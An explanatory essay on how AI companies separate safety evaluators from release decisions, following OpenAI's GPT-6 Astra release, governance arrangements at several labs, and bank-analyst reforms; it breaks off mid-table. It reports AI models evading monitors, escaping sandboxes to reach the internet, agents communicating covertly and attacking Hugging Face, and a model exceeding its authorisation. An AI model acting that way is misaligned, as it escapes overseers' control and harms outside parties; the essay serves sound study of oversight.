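# Checking safety conditions before AI deployment when evaluators do not make the release decision

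## What a deployment condition is and who checks it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies that commit them to hold a model back until it meets certain safety requirements. Each requirement is a safety condition, which must be met before the company may train a model further, use it in its own work or release it to customers. These conditions usually have an if-then form: if the model can do a specified dangerous thing, then specified safeguards must be working before the company proceeds.

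The evaluator is the person or body, inside or outside the company, that checks whether the condition holds. The decision-maker is the person or body with the power to approve, delay or stop the deployment. Companies often keep the two apart because a release can be worth a great deal of money, and people who gain from an early launch are poor judges of whether the model is ready. The rules that keep them apart, called the separation, can cover whom the evaluators report to, how the company pays them, what information they get and what they may decide.

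### One release, step by step

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case to follow because the company published dated statements at most steps.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in late May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It covers three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two main thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

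Risk managers ordinarily fix the criterion before the results come in. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places setting criteria in the first of five stages and judging whether a risk is acceptable in the fourth. At the first stage, nobody has evidence about the model, and OpenAI's leadership has the final word on the text of the criteria.

OpenAI then trained and tested Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The public had the announcement but not the evidence held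 by the staff who had run the tests.

OpenAI then compared the model with the threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was indeed Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Since the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a fresh set from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also set it to work on a hardened browser, where it built a chain of exploits that ended with commands running on the host computer. This is fairly strong evidence. The threshold is a claim that the model can do something, and the model did much of it in front of people qualified to judge. (How many systems count as "many" is still a matter of judgement.)

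The other comparison, whether the safeguards were good enough, was harder. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet have a safeguards standard for Critical models and instead required a halt to further development until one existed. OpenAI says that in summer 2026 it delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August, which was less than a full halt. It is debatable whether this complied with the framework, since the formal designation came only on 1 September, when OpenAI already considered its protections sufficient.

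In the same post, OpenAI said those protections had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated exercise with tempting shortcuts through the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but neither the framework nor the September post includes a passing score, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% is enough.

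Under the framework, staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to deploy, accepts any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. The people who make the final decision therefore work largely from reports and recommendations, and the people with the most detailed evidence don't have a vote. It is hard to tell how this process went for Astra, because OpenAI's post of 1 September uses "we" throughout and doesn't distinguish what the advisory group recommended from what the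 leadership decided.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first restricting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less useful to the systems that monitor it than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade those systems when testers instructed it to. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for evasion, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The company still approved the release with a known uncertainty unresolved, which is what "accepting residual risk" means in practice.

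The last step has no end date because OpenAI planned from the start to widen access to the restricted functions and recalibrate the safeguards, which would change what it had checked. The framework calls for a new review if a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The advisory group decides what the framework covers in ambiguous cases. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again even when the company has changed nothing, if outsiders have found new ways to draw capabilities out of a model. The clearance given to GPT-6 Astra in September also does not carry over to the newer versions, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to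 have more time to meet its safety standards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

### Two information gaps

The company knows more about its model than an outside evaluator because it has every intermediate version, the training data, the failed tests and the product plans. It also controls much of what an outsider gets. Under OpenAI's framework, independent evaluators test capabilities if the company deems it warranted and when such testing is "available and feasible", and the company may redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property. As of November 2026, companies across the industry still did much of their testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

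Which version evaluators test matters a lot. OpenAI's published exploit-building results for Astra come from the configuration with special access for defensive work, not the default one that ordinary customers use. An outsider who received only the default version would have measured a different configuration, perhaps without knowing it.

Limited time widens this gap. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to full expert attack exercises that can take several weeks. Astra was released 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about it. The institute described these tiers after its first year of work, and testers may well be faster now. Its broader concern was that the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe.

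The other gap is between the evaluator and the decision-maker, and it can exist even when they work in the same building. Suppose a tester runs a model on a set of hacking tasks and it solves 30%, below the threshold for concern. The tester also knows that the score was 20% on Monday, that it rose each time she improved the instructions, and that she stopped on Thursday because the report was due. A chief executive who reads only "30%, below threshold" doesn't know this, and may approve a model that would have crossed the threshold with another week of work. This would be a false clearance, a finding that a condition is met when it is not.

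OpenAI's framework does allow for this sort of knowledge. The report to the advisory group includes noteworthy observations that affect how to read the scores, and the company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But someone still has to decide which observations are noteworthy, and each further summary written for more senior people could omit them.

### Knowing and proving

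Closing a gap in knowledge does not always help, because a person can know something without being able to prove it. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, calls a fact observable if the parties involved can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party, such as an auditor, a board or a court, with evidence the third party can inspect.

A homeowner comes back early and finds the painter putting the top coat straight onto bare wood, so both know that he skipped the primer. A month later, a small-claims judge sees only a white door and hears two conflicting accounts. The missing primer was observable to the homeowner and the painter but not verifiable by the judge. A dated photograph of the bare wood would have made it verifiable too.

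Evaluators of AI models run into the same difficulty. In November 2026 the research organisation Apollo Research agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the disclosure terms. Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI's employees, but Apollo may not publish what they learn from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An assessor could therefore be sure, from a conversation, that a test had been cut short, while readers of the published report would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule is partly reasonable, because a remark in a corridor is weak evidence and employees who expect to be quoted will say less. But it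 also means that if a condition rests on what employees know, and not on records that others can inspect, an outsider may be able to check it but not to prove it.

### Checking before and checking after

Ex ante verification means checking, before a deployment, that the condition governing it holds. Ex post verification means checking afterwards. If a guest has a nut allergy, reading the label before serving the cake is an ex ante check, and watching how the guest feels after the first slice is an ex post one. The ex post check is in a way more accurate, since it measures the outcome that matters, but it comes too late to prevent a reaction.

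After-the-fact checks on AI models are useful when someone can act on them quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's policy post of November 2026, describes a "control room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. That may be soon enough if a model has begun to do something slow and reversible. However, OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and only if it would be severe, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Later checks help least with harms like these, which is why the check before deployment matters so much.

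### Why release day can be too late

Deployment includes internal deployment, although for a long time "before deployment" roughly meant "before public release". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, because their most valuable use is in AI research, where labour is scarce and expensive. They also think it likely that companies will only ever use some systems internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. A check tied to public release would never take place for those systems.

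Whether the difference between internal and public deployment matters depends on the kind of harm. A criminal generally can't misuse a model until he has access to it. But a model that takes harmful actions itself can do so before any customer uses it, if it has the necessary tools and permissions, and employees' copies may have more of these than anyone else's. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, Slack (the company's messaging system), code repositories and internal infrastructure.

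Safety incidents have already happened during training and internal testing, too early for even a perfect check on the eve of release to catch them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, a month after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents in such a test compromised another company's systems. IT之家 reported that on 20 September a model still in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited access to the internet, after which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

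One remedy is to attach conditions to earlier stages, so that one model can face several at different dates. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High cyber capability needs strong security controls during development, protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and protection against misuse before external release. For Astra, the company added an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and which the model must pass before internal use. OpenAI has since proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation (ideally a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable) should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal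 use to public release.

Earlier conditions make sense, but they are harder to check from outside. Anyone can test a released model, but Stix and colleagues point out that very little is public about internal deployments. They found no public evidence either way on whether companies use these systems with less scrutiny. Moving the condition to an earlier stage therefore catches more of the danger but relies more on the company's own account.

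### What distance protects and what it costs

The case for keeping evaluators away from commercial decisions is that it protects their judgement. The AI Security Institute says outside evaluators get their legitimacy from being independent and free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is not a finding, but it describes the pressure that separation is meant to resist. An evaluator whose career depends on the launch would feel that pressure even if nobody gave an order.

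Distance from the company can also leave an evaluator with less information and influence. An evaluator who never attends product meetings does not hear that the launch version will be able to browse the web, and may spend three weeks testing a configuration that nobody intends to ship. Even when the evaluator's findings are right, they may have no effect if the evaluator has no part in the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is close to the business. Its members are company leaders, so they are well placed to know what is going on, but the leadership whose plans they assess appoints them for one-year terms and can go ahead without them. A government institute is further from the business and no chief executive can replace its staff, but it has only the access and time that the company allows.

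The separation consists of different rules with different drawbacks, so it shouldn't be treated as a single scale from close to distant. Breaking the link between an evaluator's pay and the launch date takes no information away from her. Withholding the product plans takes away a good deal, and it is much less clear that this improves her judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces assessments that roughly follow this logic, in which outside organisations work inside the company and see some of what its own researchers see.

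Giving the evaluator a veto over the release means her findings can no longer be ignored. But it also makes her a decision-maker, so everyone who wants the launch to go ahead has a reason to put pressure on her.

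## How companies separate risk evaluators from release decisions

A company can separate its evaluators from the release decision in some respects but not others. Suppose a tester runs biology tests on a new model. Her manager reports to the head of research, who has promised the model for June, and the product team sets her deadline. She owns shares in the company, which can dismiss her at will. She can read all the training records, and her findings go to a committee that only gives advice.

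### The parts of a separation

The reporting line determines who assigns the evaluator's work and who judges it. In the example, bad test results would embarrass the executive who has a say in the evaluator's promotion. The company could have her report to a risk officer or a board committee instead, though she might then hear less about what the research team is doing.

A company can easily keep safety staff's bonuses from depending on a launch, but it is hard to do the same with shares. Safety staff at a young company usually own a little of it, so a successful release makes them richer along with everyone else. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, despite their quite different legal structures, because AI takes so much capital. This isn't true of every decision, since OpenAI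 has delayed models for safety reasons, but the financial pressure is real. Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and a company in that position needs to keep investors enthusiastic.

Control of an evaluation's budget and schedule can matter as much as any formal right. An evaluator who has a secure job and can report directly to the board will still find little if she has only four days and too few computers.

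Evaluators' tests are worse when they lack access to training records, but keeping the tests hidden from developers can improve them. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes "assurance" evaluations run by staff outside the model development team. These staff share general findings with the developers but withhold the test prompts so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

Protection from dismissal matters most when an evaluator has bad news. Outsiders can't easily judge how well a company provides it, because people leave for many reasons. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists the senior staff who left OpenAI in 2026, including the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and Robinson himself, who worked on safety transparency and whose reasons remain unclear. *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a Wall Street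 Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information. Neither account shows that OpenAI punished anyone for an assessment. Still, such reports may make testers more cautious about talking to others, including people they ought to talk to.

Decision rights vary in strength. An evaluator with only a right to advise can tell the decision-maker that a model is unsafe, but she can't stop its release. With a right of appeal, she can take the disagreement to someone higher up, such as the board. A veto lets her stop a release by objecting, and an approval right means that the release can't happen until she agrees. If she runs out of time before reaching a decision, the company can release the model if she has only a veto, but not if it needs her approval.

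### The three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated firms usually divide responsibility for risk according to a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business and take the risks, such as a trading desk, and they are responsible for controlling those risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who set limits and challenge the first line's judgement. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do what they claim. Internal auditors report to the board, which normally also has a say in the head of audit's appointment, pay and removal.

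Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI developers, with research and product teams in the first line. The second line can normally challenge a business decision, and sometimes block it, but executives make the decision and answer for the result. So an AI company whose safety group only advises is fairly close to ordinary corporate practice. AI companies more often lack the third line, someone with a secure job who tells the board whether the tests and reviews took place as described.

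In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) listed several weaknesses of the template that had appeared in banks, including second-line staff who lacked independence from the business and others who lacked the skill to challenge it. Fixing one can worsen the other, since the people who best understand a trading desk are often former traders. This problem is probably harder for AI companies, because getting a model to show a dangerous capability takes machine-learning skill, computing power and familiarity with that model, and most of the people who have all three are in the first line.

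### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon

At OpenAI, as the GPT-6 Astra release showed, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice and the chief executive or his delegate decides. Anthropic's arrangement gave a safety officer more than advice. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. These two made the final determination together. If they chose to deploy, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy also provided a channel through which staff could report violations anonymously. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these are the steps as they stood in 2025.)

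In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was unlikely to lack information, and his seniority made him difficult to ignore. But he also had a stake in the company's success, so the arrangement separated the decision from commercial interest much less than the title suggests.

The trust is further removed from the business because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic told the trustees its deployment decision but did not need their approval. Their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board, which is a slow way to influence an imminent launch. Anthropic has also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

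The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after "the appropriate governance function" found its safety case adequate. This formally gave that function a right of approval. The February 2025 version named bodies that might fill this role, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council within Google DeepMind and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. It did not specify who sat on them, how they voted or what happened if they disagreed. All the named bodies were internal, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation with no nonprofit or trust above it.

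Amazon's structure has fewer layers. Under its Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025), the team that runs the tests reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safety report as part of the launch decision and approve the safeguards. The framework has no separate safety committee and gives the board no role in a launch. This shorter process requires fewer summaries, since each extra committee tends to want its own. But because the senior vice-president is responsible for building the model, the process depends heavily on the security officer or the lawyer being willing to object.

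### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Unlike these companies, OpenAI also has a nonprofit board committee with the power to stop a release. Its experience is relevant to other companies because Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety and security.

The committee initially had little separation from the chief executive whose decisions it would review. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Later that year, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would join the committee alongside Altman. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the board gave it authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys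 models.

A year later the committee became part of OpenAI's legal agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The attorneys general could have objected, but they agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI. The company made these in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in a parallel agreement with Delaware, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

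#### What the agreements require

Under the first major commitment, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", when they deal with safety and security. This gives directors some protection if they delay a profitable model on safety grounds, because a shareholder will find it hard to argue that they should have put profit first.

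The rule is much less useful against a director who wants to launch too early. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough that someone who mainly wants the revenue can argue that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner. A court can read the minutes of the meeting, but it cannot tell from them what his motives were. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing no longer contained the word "safely". That did not change the rule, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which remained unchanged. Delaware's summary still describes that mission as including safe development.

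The second major commitment is that the committee can require further safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is below every risk threshold in the company's own policy. This power is valuable because written thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. If a tester finds something alarming that fits none of the categories, the committee can still act on it.

The memorandum also calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which actions count as relating to safety, or whether a release needs the committee's agreement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and leaves the release decision with the company's leadership, so it doesn't answer these questions either.

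The Safety Advisory Group's role is also less secure than it looks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates that opposed the company's restructuring, found that this policy omits the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Breaching the newer policy can bring legal penalties, while the penalties for breaching the older one, which includes the group's role, are less clear.

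#### What the committee can see

The chair may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This is generous access for an outside overseer, but it is limited to what management sends to the board, which would not normally include a strange log entry that an engineer mentions to her manager.

The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the company must provide, free of charge, the personnel and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. Testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, a 2026 court case over OpenAI's restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A committee with the power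 to halt a release probably needs staff who can read test logs, even though a nonprofit that mainly gives grants does not.

#### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Nearly everyone on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit also sits on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors who never discuss the business may not understand what they are overseeing. But it also means that when the nonprofit's board has to restrain the company, most of the people making that decision are the company's own directors.

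The overlap grew in July 2026, when David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain noted that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He understands model evaluation much more as a tester does than a bank executive would.

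Christiano's appointment is a slightly awkward fit with the California memorandum, which called for one *current* nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had described an existing director moving off the company's board, but Christiano was a newcomer, so nobody moved. His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which calls only for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. The advocacy scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but counts only two non-overlapping directors out of 11.

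The appointment also shows that separation can have drawbacks. Christiano is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role. His move to the committee therefore leaves the government's evaluators without his expertise in their central task. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

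#### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's own testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many others the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused a delay. He said that nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony from the person best placed to know is good evidence that the committee does more than read reports. It is weaker evidence that the committee can stop a release that management badly wants, because the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback might mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays did the company little harm. The informal delays may be more informative, because they suggest that a model normally waits while the committee's questions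 are outstanding. If so, the committee's right works in practice more like a requirement for its approval than a veto.

#### Enforcing the agreements

The memorandum between California and OpenAI is much firmer than a company policy, which the company can usually rewrite. Either party can take disputes about it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI must give the state advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general relied on information from OpenAI and kept all his rights if that information turns out to be wrong.

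The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, however, and has no schedule of fines. It gives employees and members of the public no role in enforcing it. An engineer who believed the company had overridden the committee could tell the state, but the state would decide whether to act.

Some of the commitments are much easier to enforce than others. Anyone can check whether a director sits on one board or two, and a missing notice to the state would leave a gap in dated correspondence. The rule that only the mission may count is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to prove broken. Not For Private Gain marked it "potentially noncompliant" on the ground that safety incidents at OpenAI cast doubt on the company's priorities. But people who think only of the mission can also make mistakes that lead to incidents.

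The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain found that it had published none by early September 2026, before the restructuring's first anniversary in late October. It is unclear whether one appeared later in the year. The memorandum gives no exact publication date and doesn't require the report to describe the committee's decisions, which are what outsiders most want to know about. When California did sue OpenAI in November, the claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) were about public nuisance and unfair business practices.

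### Who saw the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face incident tested how this structure handles problems that arise far from a release decision. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline of events from OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports.

In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet without permission. From 12 May, agents that the company meant to isolate from one another left messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

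On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate, then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

Several people saw parts of the problem. The May team saw the messages, the responders saw the suspicious activity, and whoever repaired the server saw the crash. One employee later acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The responders advised against stopping in June, and the public account doesn't identify who allowed the tests to restart in July. It also isn't known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since said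 the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

No step in this sequence was a release, so the tests could continue without anyone compiling a report for the Safety Advisory Group or a chief executive signing anything. The tests continued by default, and anyone who wanted to stop them had to argue for stopping with only part of the evidence. The committee could halt a release, but it would have needed to know that something was wrong with a test.

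The usual reason for separating evaluators from commercial decisions doesn't fit this case very well either, because the evaluation itself was the dangerous activity. The people running it had a legitimate reason to continue, since the tests were how OpenAI would find out what its models could do. Commercial pressure may have affected the schedule or the level of supervision, as California alleges. But a tester with no shares and a guaranteed job could have made the same mistake on 27 June if she had seen only what the responders saw. Changing testers' pay would have been less useful than a rule that any unexplained escape or crash pauses the test until someone outside the testing team agrees to restart it.

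The automated record was also incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations, so even a well-informed committee would have had to rely on what staff happened to notice.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, an assessment did change a release decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back.

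The finding was easier to act on than the signs in May and June. It concerned one named model, came from tests staff had set up to look for this kind of behaviour, and arrived before a decision that someone had to make anyway. The decision-makers did not have to work out that a crashed server and some odd messages were connected.

The delay does not show that the formal separation worked. By late September OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face incident and was facing an investigation by California's attorney general. Another release that went wrong would have badly hurt its business, so safety and the company's financial interest may, unusually, have both favored delay. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether the advisory group recommended the delay, the leadership chose it on its own, or the Safety and Security Committee insisted on it.

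Restraint can still put a company at a disadvantage when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI made this point about a different decision, its pause that September in training and evaluating its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Rules about whom evaluators report to cannot remove that pressure on the person who decides.

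### What happened when banks separated their analysts

These arrangements at AI companies are too new and too private for anyone to measure their effects. Investment banks have a longer record. In the late 1990s, their research analysts told investors which shares to buy, while their bankers earned fees from the companies that had issued those shares. Analysts who helped win banking business could expect higher pay, and a "sell" rating could lose the bank a client.

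In April 2003, ten large firms agreed with US regulators to pay about $1.4 billion and strengthen the separation between their analysts and bankers. Analysts stopped reporting to bankers, and bankers no longer had a say in analysts' pay or in which companies analysts covered. Senior management had to set the research budget without regard to banking revenue. Bankers and analysts could still talk about certain matters, but generally with a lawyer or compliance officer present. For five years, the firms also had to buy independent research for their customers.

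Ratings did become less favorable. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that the share of "buy" ratings fell from about 74% in mid-2000 to about 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from about 2% to 17%. Much of this happened before the settlement took effect. Share prices were collapsing, and regulators had already introduced other rules, including one that made firms disclose the distribution of their ratings, so the change can't all be attributed to the settlement.

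A better test is whether analysts still favoured their own bank's clients. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms a banking relationship no longer made an optimistic rating more likely, but analysts with such a relationship were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Separation had removed the more visible bias, but an analyst could still favour a client by rating its shares "hold" when he thought "sell".

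Enforcement seems to have made a large difference. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared banks that regulators had sanctioned in the settlement with banks that they had not. Bias towards clients fell substantially at the sanctioned banks but persisted at the others, even though industry-wide rules against conflicts of interest applied to both. The sanctioned banks were also larger and more closely watched, which might explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a published policy is enough on its own.

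Ratings also became less informative overall after the reforms, according to Kadan and colleagues, who judged this by how share prices reacted to them. Optimistic ratings became more informative because they were rarer, but neutral and pessimistic ones became less informative. The wall between analysts and bankers does not explain all of this loss. Many firms switched from five rating categories to three at about the same time, and a coarser scale conveys less even if the analyst knows just as much.

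Such a wall would probably hinder evaluators at an AI company more than it hinders stock analysts at a bank. An analyst who can't speak freely to the bankers still has audited accounts, earnings calls and competitors' figures to work from. An evaluator cut off from the people who trained a model has very little published material to use.

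## How much of the evaluators' knowledge reaches the decision-maker

An evaluator who knows exactly how dangerous a model is may still fail to convey this to the chief executive. If she cannot prove what she knows, he has only her word for it, and he may suspect that she always exaggerates the danger a little. Economists call unprovable statements of this kind cheap talk, because a false one is as easy to make as a true one.

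### Advice without proof

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard theory of cheap talk, which economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. In a simple version, the risk from an AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The evaluator sees the number and makes a report. The decision-maker sees only the report and chooses a level of caution on the same scale, for example by restricting access more or less tightly. He wants the caution to match the risk, and his loss is the square of the difference, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The evaluator wants the caution to exceed the risk by a fixed amount, b, and her loss is the square of the distance from that higher target. Both know b.

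Suppose b is 0.05 and the risk is 0.30. The decision-maker wants caution of 0.30 and the evaluator wants 0.35. She would report 0.35 if he took her reports at face value, and 0.40 if he learned to subtract 0.05. She always has a reason to add 0.05 more than he subtracts, so he can't rely on any exact figure she gives him.

Vaguer reports can be credible. Suppose the evaluator says only whether the risk is low, medium or high, and the decision-maker acts as if the risk were the average for that band. To exaggerate, the evaluator would have to move up a whole band, which would usually produce far more caution than even she wants.

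This works only if the bands are the right size. When the risk lies exactly on a boundary, the evaluator must be indifferent between the two words, so the level of caution she wants must be equally far from the midpoints of the two bands. This happens only if the upper band is 4b longer than the lower one. With N bands, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, and the bands fit on the scale only if this total is less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is the maximum number of distinct credible reports.

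With b at 0.05, three bands need 0.6 of the scale for their extra lengths and four would need 1.2, so she can make three credible reports:

| Report | True risk | Caution chosen |
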